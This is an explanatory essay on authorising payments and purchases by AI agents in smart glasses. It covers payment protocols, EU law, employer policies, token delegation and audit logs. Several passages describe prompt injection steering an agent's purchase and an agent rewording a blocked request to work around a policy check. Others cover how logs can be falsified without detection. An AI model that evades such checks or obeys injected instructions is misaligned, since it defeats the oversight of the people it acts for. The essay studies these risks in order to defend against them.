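Suppose the camera captures the passer-by's trainers at an angle, and the model mistakes them for a similar pair. The agent then looks up the wrong product, and the merchant correctly signs an order for it. The price is under the limit, the hashes match and every signature is valid, so the order passes all the protocol's checks and the wrong shoes arrive.

AP2 covers a version of this problem under "manipulated discovery", where an injected instruction steers the agent towards a bad product. It relies on the merchant's signature to guarantee that the offer is genuine and on spending limits to cap the loss. This doesn't overstate what signatures can do, but with a $200 limit the wearer could still spend up to $200 on shoes they don't want, though they may be able to return them.

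The trusted surface gives the wearer a chance to catch the error, but showing only the product's name won't help much, because someone who points at a stranger's shoes probably doesn't know what they are called. A catalogue photo next to the camera's picture would make the comparison much easier. Glasses without a display can't show either picture, so a purchase that starts from something the wearer saw is a good candidate for a check on the phone.

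The value of a signed mandate as evidence also depends on who signs it. Under AP2, a mandate can be signed with either the user's own credential or a key belonging to the agent's provider, and the sample open mandates use a provider's key. The provider's signature shows that its system recorded an approval. If the wearer later denies having approved the purchase, the main evidence comes from the company whose agent made it. A separate wallet or banking app that signs with the user's credential provides more independent evidence.

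The documentation describes AP2 as anchoring payments to "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", which seems too strong. A signature is good evidence that an approval took place and that nobody has changed the terms since, but it doesn't show that the person wanted those terms. AP2 can't prevent approval fatigue, and a valid signature could make a careless approval harder to challenge.

Glasses without a display also lack an obvious trusted surface. AP2's examples of such a surface are a deterministic part of the agent's own app, a wallet or bank app, and a phone platform or browser. Software on the glasses could perhaps serve as one by reading out a fixed sentence, as for other confirmations. For an open mandate, the wearer would have to listen to a long list of permitted items, shops, amounts and dates, so setting it up on a phone and letting the glasses use it later seems more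 practical.

These protections apply only if both sides support them. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates become active only if the business and the agent's platform both declare support for them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. When an agent shops through an ordinary browser, as OpenClaw does in VisionClaw, the shop generally receives only a normal order.

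### One-time cards in Muse

Meta's Muse can pay with one-time cards through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. A one-time card has a number that works for a single purchase, so the shop never receives the user's real card number. If criminals later steal the shop's records, or an injected instruction makes the agent reveal the one-time number after the purchase, they can't use that number to buy anything else.

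The one-time card protects the user's card details, which matters because an agent may buy from many shops the user has never heard of. But it doesn't show that the user wanted the purchase. If Muse misreads a label and orders decaffeinated coffee by mistake, the payment still goes through. If a product page tricks Muse into buying from a fake shop, the card limits the theft to one payment but doesn't stop that payment.

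The agreement has to come from somewhere else, which in Muse is the rule that the user approves every purchase. That approval is between the user and Meta, so a shop that receives only a card number can't tell whether anyone approved the order or its amount. AP2's payment token, like a one-time card, works for only one transaction, but it comes with a signed description of the order. A one-time card combined with a checkout mandate would protect both the card number and the terms of the purchase.

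### Paying by voice in China

In China, wearers of Rokid's smart glasses can pay through Alipay. The wearer looks at a shop's QR code and says the payment command, and a voiceprint check replaces a password or fingerprint. Alipay has also developed its system for use with other makers' glasses.

A shop's QR code works well for payments through smart glasses because it identifies the payee exactly, so the payee doesn't have to be inferred from the shopfront. The wearer states the amount. The identity check relies heavily on the wearer's voiceprint, which makes it vulnerable to cloned speech. An attacker would normally also need to play the cloned voice close to the right pair of glasses, which makes large-scale fraud harder but is less of an obstacle for a colleague or flatmate.

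A criminal can also paste a sticker with a false QR code over the shop's own, and the payment then goes to the criminal even if the voice check works. The glasses should therefore read out the payee's registered name before the wearer confirms. This only helps if the wearer knows what name to expect, and a small shop's registered name may be very different from the name on its sign.

### Jio's demonstration and UPI Circle

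In October 2026, the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio demonstrated camera glasses that can make payments. They use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), through which people in India pay instantly from their bank accounts. According to ETV Bharat's *IMC 2026* (2026), the wearer looks at the shop's QR code and says, in Hindi, "Hello Jio, scan this QR code and pay 5 rupees". The system asks aloud for confirmation, and after the wearer says "yes", it checks the UPI details and pays the shop.

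It is unclear how Jio establishes who said "yes". Mint's *These AI glasses can make online payments via UPI* (2026) reports that Jio has not disclosed the full details of its authentication, limits or safeguards, and warns that the payment feature has been demonstrated but not launched. TelecomTalk's *Jio AI Glasses Could Bring UPI Payments* (2026) says much the same. A spoken "yes" alone is weak authorisation in a busy market, because the shopkeeper benefits from the payment and is close enough to say it.

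Aaj Tak's *Jio ने पेश किया कैमरे और AI वाला चश्मा* (2026) reports that the wearer of Jio's smart glasses can pay up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 in total without unlocking a phone. It attributes these limits to the rules of UPI Circle, not to Jio. UPI Circle lets a primary user allow others to pay from the primary user's bank account. The figures match those of the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) gives a maximum of ₹5,000 per transaction and ₹15,000 per month for each full delegation. Business Today's *BHIM introduces UPI Circle delegation for seniors young users* (2025) gave the same monthly limit in November 2025, when it described the feature's arrival in the payment app BHIM.

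The largest loss in one month from a single delegation is therefore ₹15,000, which takes only three payments of ₹5,000. A primary user can have up to five secondary users, so the most that could leave the account through full delegation is

5 × ₹15,000 = ₹75,000 a month

A delegation can last from one month to five years. If nobody noticed the theft, a thief could take ₹15,000 a month for five years, or ₹900,000 in total. This is an extreme case, since the primary user can set a lower limit and monitor the payments, but a monthly cap protects people only if somebody checks the account. The cap may also reset at the start of each calendar month, in which case a thief could take ₹30,000 in the two days either side of the reset.

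The ₹5 payment in the demonstration is a thousandth of the reported ₹5,000 limit for one payment. A spoken "yes" seems adequate for ₹5, but much less so for ₹5,000. Under UPI Circle's rules, Jio could set a lower limit for voice payments and send larger ones to the phone.

UPI Circle does most of its identity checking at setup. FinTech BizNews' *BHIM Goes Live With UPI Circle Full Delegation* explains that in BHIM the primary user selects their relationship to the secondary user, verifies that person's identity with documents, sets the monthly limit and the period, and authorises the arrangement with a UPI PIN. After a short cooling-off period, the secondary user can pay without asking each time. Under partial delegation, the secondary user only starts a payment, and the primary user completes it with the PIN. NPCI applies the normal UPI limits to these payments.

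Full delegation is a standing permission with a cap, much like an open payment mandate without a list of acceptable goods. It was meant for relatives and employees, and it isn't obvious how smart glasses fit into it. If the wearer's assistant counts as a secondary user of the wearer's own account, the initial document check identifies a person, not the software used in the shop. Partial delegation would give stronger evidence of approval, but the wearer would have to take out the phone to enter the PIN, and Jio was demonstrating a way to avoid that.

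### EU rules on the amount and the payee

UPI Circle caps the total and leaves individual payments fairly open. The EU's approach to online payments is closer to AP2's closed mandate. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) generally requires strong customer authentication when a person starts an electronic payment. This means using at least two independent elements from among something the payer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a registered phone) or is (such as a fingerprint).

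For remote payments, PSD2 also ties the authentication to a specific amount and payee. This requirement is usually called dynamic linking, and AP2 lists it under that name in its glossary. Under PSD2's technical standards, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication must produce a code valid only for those two, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The digest check in an authorisation gate works in much the same way.

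Glasses without a display could plausibly meet this rule when the wearer is present. The device reads out "€9.40 to Northgate Coffee", the wearer approves, and the bank issues a code for that amount and that shop. The glasses might count as something the wearer has if the bank has registered them, and a voiceprint might count as something the wearer is. A tap or a plain "yes" would count as neither. However, the standards also require the bank to protect the information "displayed" to the payer, and a spoken sentence may not count as displayed. The voice check might also be too weak, and the bank would have to defend its strength to its supervisor.

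Purchases the agent makes alone fit dynamic linking less well, because it needs a specific amount and an open mandate for "up to $200" sets only a maximum. By the time the amount is known, the wearer is no longer there to authenticate it. Remote payments of up to €30 can be exempt, as long as the payments since the last full authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. This would cover a packet of coffee but not the trainers. For larger purchases, the simplest solution is for the agent to prepare the order and the wearer to authenticate the final amount on a phone.

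EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of PSD2. It will apply only after a transition period, so the existing rules still matter for anyone designing glasses now. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the requirement to link authentication to the amount and the payee. It would also have allowed both authentication elements to come from the same category if they were independent. That could allow a combination such as voice and iris recognition, though two checks on the same recorded voice would hardly be independent.

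### The order with an obligation to pay

The Consumer Rights Directive protects the decision to buy, separately from PSD2's protection of the payment. An online trader has to state the product's main features and total price directly before the consumer orders, and the consumer has to acknowledge explicitly that the order means paying. If the consumer orders by pressing a button "or a similar function", its label has to read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. A consumer isn't bound by an order that breaks this rule.

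In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the circumstances around it. On glasses without a display, a user may confirm by tapping a touchpad, which has no words on it, or by answering "yes" to "shall I go ahead?", which doesn't mention payment. A question such as "To order this and pay €9.40, say 'buy ground coffee'" comes much closer to meeting the requirement. Whether a spoken reply is legally a "similar function" is unsettled, but the explicit acknowledgement is necessary either way.

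When a device has little space or time to present information, the directive lets the trader give a shorter list on the device and supply the rest in another suitable way. The shorter list includes the main features of the product, the trader's identity, the total price and any right of withdrawal. An assistant could just about fit this list into a spoken question, but each purchase would take longer.

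When an agent shops in a browser, it presses the order button itself, so the wearer never sees the label, even if the shop has worded it perfectly. One could argue that the wearer acknowledged the obligation to pay when they approved the purchase through the glasses, or that the agent acted for them as a human assistant might. But a shop can't safely rely on either argument without a record of what the wearer heard, and it loses the sale if the order isn't binding. Merchants therefore have a commercial reason to ask for a closed checkout mandate that the wearer has approved in person, even where a card payment would go through without one.

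## How an employer's policy and the wearer's consent combine

An employee who buys something for work through smart glasses usually spends the employer's money, so they may hear and confirm every detail of the order and still have no power to authorise it. The employer's approval alone isn't enough either, because the employer has no right to use the employee's private accounts and doesn't know whether the assistant has understood the request.

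A technician repairing a pump might look at a leaking valve through company glasses and say "order me a new one of these". Zhang and colleagues recount that Google adapted an early version of its Glass headset for this kind of work in manufacturing, logistics and field service.

### Permission by role, attribute and task

An employer can grant permission by role, so that every technician may order parts and every supervisor may approve orders. This is easy to manage because access follows the job. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes how joining a company, changing department, being promoted or leaving could each change what an employee's AI agents can reach. But a technician has the same role at home on a Sunday, so permission based on role alone would still let the glasses order parts when nobody wants them to.

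Attribute-based permission depends on facts at the moment of the request, such as the site, the shift and the state of the device. Device state could include who owns the headset, who has signed in and whether that person is still wearing it. The headset's sensors can supply some of these facts but may be inaccurate. For instance, satellite positioning is unreliable indoors, so a rule about the site may need a second source of location data, such as the plant's wireless network.

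Permission by task covers one job and ends with it. If work order 4417 calls for replacing a pump's inlet valve, the technician's assistant may order that valve until somebody closes the job. This is the closest of the three to least privilege. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. Employers have a partial answer that consumers mostly lack, because a repair often starts with a written work order. The order lists a part number, which software can compare with the one the camera read off the valve.

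### The combining rule

An action should go ahead only if four conditions hold at the same time:

allow = W ∧ G ∧ C ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and". W means that the wearer has the right to take the action. G means that the employer has granted the agent permission to take actions of that kind. C means that the device and its surroundings meet the employer's conditions. R means that everyone whose approval the policy requires has given it.

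Each condition can only take permissions away. When an apprentice wears the glasses, an agent with access to the whole purchasing system can do no more there than the apprentice is allowed to do. A director with wide rights doesn't pass all of them to the agent by wearing the headset.

The wearer's consent belongs to R, so a "yes" can only complete a permission, not create one. A supervisor's approval has the same limit. A strong approval shouldn't make up for a missing condition. If a system accepts a fingerprint from a technician who isn't on site, for example, it requires either check instead of both, and an attacker needs to defeat only the weaker one.

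### Ordering a valve

An employer might write the policy for the technician's glasses like this:

1. Refuse anything that these rules don't permit.
2. Technicians may order a part if it is on an open work order in their name.
3. They must be on shift, at the site on the work order, and signed in to a company headset.
4. They must confirm the part, the quantity and the total price.
5. If the parts ordered for the job come to £200 or less in total, nobody else has to approve.
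6. Above £200 and up to £2,000, a supervisor must approve too. Supervisors can't approve their own orders.
7. Above £2,000, nobody may order through the glasses.
8. Nobody may shut down or bypass a safety system through the glasses, whoever asks or approves.
9. Check every condition again just before placing the order.

The employer's policy therefore automatically allows an order of up to £200, but the technician still has to check that the assistant picked the right valve. The table shows how the rules apply to four requests, each for a different job.

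| Request | Wearer's rights | Agent's scope | Device and context | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a £140 valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | The technician confirms | The order goes out |
| Order a £900 valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | The technician confirms, but the supervisor hasn't answered | The order waits |
| Order a £140 valve from home after the shift | Yes | Yes | No | The technician would confirm | Refused |
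| Shut down a gas alarm near the pump | Perhaps, at the control panel | No | Yes | A supervisor would approve | Refused |

The assistant shouldn't ask for confirmation of the third request, because the wearer's approval couldn't make it acceptable. It could offer to save a draft for the next shift. The fourth request may be reasonable, and the technician may have authority to isolate the alarm by hand. The rule restricts the glasses because a misheard word or an injected instruction could otherwise disable the alarm. The employer should also give the agent no credentials for the safety system, so that a mistake in the policy doesn't expose that system.

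Rule 5 applies the £200 limit to the total for the job because a limit on each order would allow five orders of £180, or £900 in all, without a supervisor seeing any of them. A technician in a hurry might split a purchase this way, and so might an agent looking for a way around a refusal.

Under Rule 9, if the technician's shift ends at 18:00 and the supervisor approves the £900 valve at 18:20, the order fails. To avoid this, an employer could reasonably require the technician to be on shift when making the request but not when the supervisor approves it. The price, the work order and the technician's employment would still need a second check, because a change in any of them could make the order wrong.

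### What a policy engine does

A policy engine is software that checks a request against written rules and returns a decision, which the authorisation gate enforces. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, is one example. Each request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context (other relevant facts). For the £900 order, the principal could be the technician, the action "create order", the resource job 4417, and the context the total, the shift and the headset. Cedar refuses requests by default, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rules, which is how rules 1 and 8 need to work.

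Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so it can't by itself send an order to a supervisor. The gate can run a second check to see whether Cedar would allow the order if a supervisor had approved it. If so, the gate seeks the approval and, if it is granted, resubmits the request with the approval in the context.

Booth and colleagues list Next Generation Access Control as another candidate for agents. It represents users, objects and their attributes as a graph and can update the policy when an event occurs. For example, closing a work order could remove the permission to order its parts.

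Any such engine is only as reliable as the facts it receives. If the assistant's model supplies the price, an injected instruction could make the model output £190 for a £900 valve, and the engine would then apply the rule for a £190 purchase. The gate should take the price from the supplier's quote, the shift from the staff rota and the part from the work order.

### Acting for the technician or posing as the technician

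To apply the combining rule, the order system must be able to identify the request as coming from an agent acting for this technician. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, conveys permissions in an access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of using these tokens on somebody's behalf. In impersonation, any system that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the technician, whereas in delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both.

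Impersonation needn't be dishonest, and the token can still limit what the agent does and for how long. But an order system that receives only the technician's identity can't apply a stricter rule to orders placed through the glasses than to orders the technician types. A shop has the same problem when OpenClaw buys from it through a browser.

To get a delegated token through token exchange, the agent sends the employer's authorisation server one token for the technician and one for itself. It also specifies which system it needs to use and what it needs to do there. The server checks both tokens. The technician's token may include a "may_act" entry that names who is allowed to act for them. The server then issues a new token that names the technician as the subject and the agent in an "act" entry, so the order system can check W and G together. If the agent sends only the technician's token,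 the server can't issue a delegated token.

When one agent passes work to another, the token can nest the earlier agents inside the "act" entry. However, Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its access decision only on the main entries and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as information only. Suppose the assistant in the glasses hands a request to a maintenance agent, which contacts the safety system. The maintenance agent is now the current agent, so a rule against requests "through the glasses" would no longer apply if it relied on the nested history. The employer can avoid this by leaving safety functions out of the permissions at the first exchange, or by recording the glasses in a main entry of every later token.

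Cancelling a token can also take longer than an employer expects, because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the employer withdraws the technician's access at 14:00, a one-hour token issued at 13:59 may work until 14:59 unless the order system checks with the server. The example tokens in the specification last one minute and one hour. For glasses that can make purchases, about a minute seems much better.

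McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated agents across different kinds of token. The document is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard, and expires on 1 November 2026.

### A supervisor's approval on a second device

The £900 valve needs an answer from somebody who isn't wearing the glasses. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a method, known as CIBA, for starting a transaction on one device and approving it on another. For the valve, it could work as follows:

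1. The gate sends the employer's identity service a request that identifies the supervisor.
2. The service immediately returns a reference number and contacts the supervisor's phone.
3. The supervisor authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. The gate gets the result by asking repeatedly, by waiting for a notification, or by having the service send it directly.

The request can include a short "binding message" that both devices show, so people can check that they are dealing with the same transaction. Glasses without a display would have to read it out. A code such as "Delta 47" links the two devices but doesn't describe the order, so the supervisor's screen also needs to show the part, the price, the job and ideally the camera picture.

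CIBA's examples include a bank teller authenticating a customer and a shopper approving a payment on a phone. Using it for a supervisor's approval goes slightly beyond these examples. The tokens it returns identify the supervisor, so if the gate used them to place the order, the order would look like the supervisor's own purchase. The gate should keep these tokens as evidence of approval and place the order with the delegated token that names the technician and the agent. CIBA also has an optional secret code that protects people from unwanted prompts. Only the person who receives the prompt should know the code, so the technician can't supply the supervisor's. The employer could instead allow only its own gate to send these requests.

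A second person adds most when they can see something the first can't. The supervisor may know that the store has a spare valve, and can easily compare part numbers on a phone screen. But a supervisor who assumes the technician has checked everything adds very little, and one who receives fifty requests a day is as prone to approval fatigue as anyone else. The risk of fatigue is a good reason not to set the £200 threshold much lower.

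### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data. The employer could make its order system's functions available through an MCP server, and the assistant would connect as a client. The current rules, dated 28 July, are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). They make authorisation optional, so an employer has to require it.

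If a server does use these rules, each access token is valid only for that server. The client must name the server when it requests the token, and the server must not accept or pass on tokens meant for other servers. A malicious parts catalogue that received the assistant's token therefore couldn't use it to open the order system.

If a token doesn't cover an action, the server can refuse and name the missing permissions, and the client can then request a broader token. The server may work out which permissions are needed from the details of the request. For the valve order, the order system could require an extra permission for any job above £200 and issue it only after the supervisor approves. In the standard flow, though, the client opens a browser for the user to authorise the new token. Glasses without a display can't show one, so authorisation would have to go through CIBA or a phone.

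The client also has to request its earlier permissions along with the new ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents this as useful for agents that work for a long time across several systems. But an agent that keeps adding permissions may end up with far more than its current job requires, which is in tension with least privilege. Starting each work order with a new, narrowly scoped token would avoid this.

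In the standard version of MCP, each user authorises each connection. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves this decision to the employer's identity provider, the service where staff sign in. The provider checks the employee's groups, roles and any access conditions, and issues a signed grant if the policy allows the connection. The client exchanges the grant for an access token from the server's own authorisation service. Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were among those adopting it. According to InfoQ (2026), the extension is meant to let users sign in once, without consenting separately to every server.

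Atlassian has built the extension into its Rovo MCP server, in a private beta. An administrator can approve a client such as Claude for the whole company, and employees can then find it already connected when they sign in, without a separate consent screen. Atlassian still checks the identity provider's grant before issuing its own tokens with limited permissions.

Removing these consent screens seems right for work systems, because the employee has no authority over the company's records and needless prompts add to approval fatigue. But the identity provider controls only which servers an employee's agent may use, not whether this £900 valve is a sensible purchase, so the order system still needs its own rules and the technician still has to check the part. MCP also leaves the employer to define conditions such as the shift or whether the headset is being worn.

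The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the server all support it, as the Model Context Protocol interest group for the extension points out. The documentation's claim that withdrawing access takes effect immediately across all clients is probably too strong, unless servers stop accepting tokens they have already issued.

### What NIST published in 2026

NIST has spent the year working towards guidance on agent identity and authorisation, and has so far published questions, warnings and design principles. It asked for information on agent security in January and published a concept paper on 5 February. In the paper, Booth and colleagues ask, among other things, how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, how to connect the agent's identity to a human's when a person approves an action, and whether an agent's identity should depend on particular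 hardware. The hardware question matters a good deal for headsets that several people share. They planned to start with companies, which have more control over their agents and systems, and possibly cover individuals' agents later.

In a post of 27 August, NIST warned against carrying old habits over to agents. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* lists these habits as credential sharing, static tokens, overly broad access and overuse of human approval. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, NIST compared frequent approval requests to the second-device sign-in prompts that wear people down. One alternative NIST described is a "flight plan", which sets out in advance what the agent may do. The valve policy is a small plan of this kind that refers larger sums to the supervisor.

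NIST followed with ten design tenets on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they drew on more than 600 responses to the concept paper and cover consumer agents as well as company ones. Under the tenets, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

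NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy attack takes delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions together, which supports the combining rule. This is expert judgement rather than a test result, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The project is meant to produce a practical guide with worked implementations.

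### Shared headsets and personal glasses

Amazon plans to give its delivery drivers over 20,000 pairs of smart glasses by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon drivers are getting AI glasses*. More than 500 drivers wore them in an 18-month pilot. In a deployment of that size, workers should be able to read which actions the glasses permit, who else has to approve those actions and what happens if a worker refuses. A short list like the valve policy would be enough.

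If two technicians share a headset, the second could end up using the first one's session. The safest design ends the session whenever the headset comes off and stores no permissions on the device for later use. But a technician who lifts the headset thirty times a shift to wipe off sweat won't want to enter a PIN each time. Tapping a staff badge on the frame is quicker. A grace period of a few seconds, in which the wearer can put the headset back on without signing in again, might be acceptable for reading instructions, but not for placing orders.

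An employer can't vouch for glasses that its employees own. It can set its order system to refuse requests from headsets it doesn't manage, but it has much less control over what their cameras capture. If an employee's own assistant reads a confidential drawing and sends it to the employee's cloud account, the employer's systems never receive the request and can't block it, so the employer would need a rule about where people may wear such glasses. An employer that lets employees use their own glasses for work also shouldn't gain access to their private messages or payment cards.

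### When the wearer and the policy disagree

If the wearer asks for something the policy forbids, the assistant should refuse and name the rule and the person who can change it. The wearer may well have a good case, as when a technician needs a £2,300 valve to restart a hospital's heating, but someone with authority over the policy should grant the exception through the normal purchasing system.

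A policy that allows a technician to order a replacement valve doesn't require them to order it. If the technician declines, perhaps because the old valve only needs a new seal, the assistant should drop the request rather than keep asking. A supervisor who disagrees can place the order in their own name. If an action is compulsory, such as reporting a gas leak, the employer may act despite a refusal, but it should do so under its own authority, tell the technician, and not record the technician as having approved.

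Rule 8 is especially hard to apply in emergencies. Silencing a gas alarm removes protection, whereas an emergency stop is meant to make the plant safe, so the policy shouldn't treat them alike. For an emergency stop, though, a physical button is better than a spoken command that has to pass through a phone and a cloud service. For other urgent actions, such as opening a gate for an ambulance, the employer can set up emergency permissions in advance that expire within minutes and require a review afterwards. The alarm system or a deliberate button press should activate these permissions. If the model could activate them based on camera images, someone might be able to open the gate with a printed sign.

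Pressure from the employer weakens consent even when every technical check passes, because an employee who expects trouble for saying no may agree to things they would otherwise refuse. This hardly matters for the valve, since the employer authorises the purchase and the technician only checks that it is the right one. It matters much more if the employer wants to use the technician's personal account or store their voiceprint. In those cases, consent should count only if the technician can refuse without penalty and has another way to do the job, such as using a badge instead of a voiceprint.

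Pressure can also make the check unreliable. A technician with too many jobs to finish in a shift may confirm that a valve is safe without looking at it. The record would then show that the technician pressed the button, which could mislead a reader into thinking that somebody had inspected the valve.

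## What an audit trail should record and what it can prove

If the valve fails, somebody will want to know whether the technician looked at it before confirming the order. A log entry that reads "confirmed, 14:32" doesn't show that. The log could show which valve the assistant proposed, which price it read out and which rule applied, but only if somebody decided beforehand to record those details.

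An audit trail is a time-ordered record of requests, decisions, approvals, actions and outcomes, kept so that others can check them. A chat history is less useful for this, because it may omit the permission check and may include an assistant's claim to have done something it never did. A debugging log, which engineers use to find software faults, may list every lost connection without identifying who approved a payment. A receipt is good evidence that a shop accepted an order, but not that the wearer asked for that product.

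### The record of a mistaken purchase

Suppose a wearer holds up an old water filter and asks the glasses to order another. The label says PF-30, but a PF-80 arrives, which doesn't fit. A useful record of this invented purchase might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 18:04:10, spoken: "Order me another one of these" |
| Evidence used | Camera frame 17, saved. The model read the label as "PF-80" |
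| Proposed action | Buy one PF-80 filter from Millbrook Home for £24, including delivery |
| Policy and decision | Purchase rules, version 6: every purchase needs approval. Sent to the wearer |
| Confirmation question | Spoken: "One PF-80 water filter from Millbrook Home costs £24, including delivery. To order it, say 'buy filter'." |
| Response | 18:04:39, spoken: "Buy filter". Audio saved, no voice check |
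| Credentials used | The wearer's session on the glasses and a one-time card |
| Result | The shop accepted an order for one PF-80. The glasses said "I've ordered the PF-80 filter" |
| Later correction | Three days later, the wearer reported the wrong filter and started a return |

An investigator finds the fault by comparing each entry with the ones before it. The saved frame shows PF-30 and the model read PF-80, so the first error was in observation. If the model had read the label correctly and then proposed a PF-80, the error would have been in inference. Authorisation followed the rules, because the purchase needed approval and got it. The wearer was holding the old filter and could have compared the numbers, but the question didn't prompt this. Execution was correct, since the shop received the order the wearer had approved. The spoken report was accurate too. If the glasses had said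 "I've ordered the same filter again", that would have been a second fault, in feedback.

Locating the fault matters because each kind of fault needs a different fix. A lower spending limit wouldn't have prevented this order, but a second photo of the label might have.

Some of these fields are easy to leave out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that lists seven minimum audit fields for agents, including the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that Muse had sent a message for Robb but not who received it. The log must also record the policy version, because an investigator who checks last month's order against today's rules may wrongly conclude that it broke the rules.

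The record should also include refused attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose email a policy check blocks. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the second attempt, nobody can tell whether the agent was working around the rule. The same applies when Muse proposes another route to a page after the user has refused access.

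Recording all this needn't slow the assistant down noticeably. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the usual wait for a response in VisionClaw.

### A hash chain with three records

The company that stores a record may have a reason to change it. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it.

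Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is enough to show how the chain works. To get each new hash, multiply the previous one by 7, add the number in the new record and keep the last two digits:

hₙ = (7 × hₙ₋₁ + xₙ) mod 100

Starting from 0, three records from the filter purchase give this chain:

| Record | Entry | Number x | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
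| 1 | Saved camera frame 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | Read the label as PF-80 | 80 | 17 | 99 |
| 3 | Ordered a PF-80 | 80 | 99 | 73 |

Suppose the model's maker wants to shift the blame to the software that placed the order, and changes record 2 to "Read the label as PF-30". Anyone who recalculates the record's hash gets 7 × 17 + 30 = 149, and keeping the last two digits gives 49. The record still contains the original hash, 99, so record 2 fails the check against its own hash.

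The maker could replace that 99 with 49. Record 2 would then pass, but record 3 would still give 99 as the previous hash, so the link between them would fail. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that checks its log in this way. The system finds the first break and reports whether a record is missing from the sequence, has the wrong previous hash or doesn't match its own hash.

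If the maker can rewrite record 3 as well, it can enter 49 as the previous hash and calculate a new hash of 23. Every check inside the log now passes, and only someone who wrote down the original final hash, 73, can tell that the log has changed. With only 100 possible values, it is also easy to find a different entry with the same hash. A stronger hash function would make that practically impossible, but it wouldn't stop the maker from recalculating the whole chain.

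### Why somebody else needs a copy

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy. After each event, this party must sign and publish a commitment, a hash that covers the whole log so far. Outside auditors collect the commitments and can demand proof that a particular event is still in the log, and that a newer commitment agrees with an older one about the events both cover.

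The design depends on auditing, because if the log's keeper knows that nobody will check a commitment, it can alter the events that commitment covers without anyone noticing. The keeper could also show the wearer one version of the log and a regulator another, so auditors have to compare the commitments they receive.

Crosby and Wallach also made the proofs much smaller by arranging the hashes in a tree. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present could take 800 MB of data with an ordinary chain but 3 KB with their tree. One wearer's log hardly needs this, since VisionClaw reports that its researchers averaged about ten requests a day. A company that runs assistants for millions of people might need it.

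*NovaFabric* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Each customer has a separate log, and a group of independent witnesses must sign each checkpoint before the customer's software accepts it. The log's keeper would then need the witnesses' cooperation to show different histories to different people.

For glasses, the wearer's phone could save the latest hash every evening as a simple start. At work, the employees' representatives could receive it too. A hash reveals nothing about the pictures or conversations behind it, so this outside copy poses almost no privacy risk. The copy has to be outside because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that an organisation keeps within its own systems still requires others to trust that organisation.

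### False entries and missing actions

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its harness (the program that runs the model, calls its tools and writes its log). In 14 runs they made the harness omit the model's reply from the log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

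Omissions can happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, 19 of 28 logs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in the logs showed that they were missing.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs, then asked three models and a group of people to judge both the altered and the original versions. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human judges, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model couldn't pick them out in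 a side-by-side comparison, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to notice.

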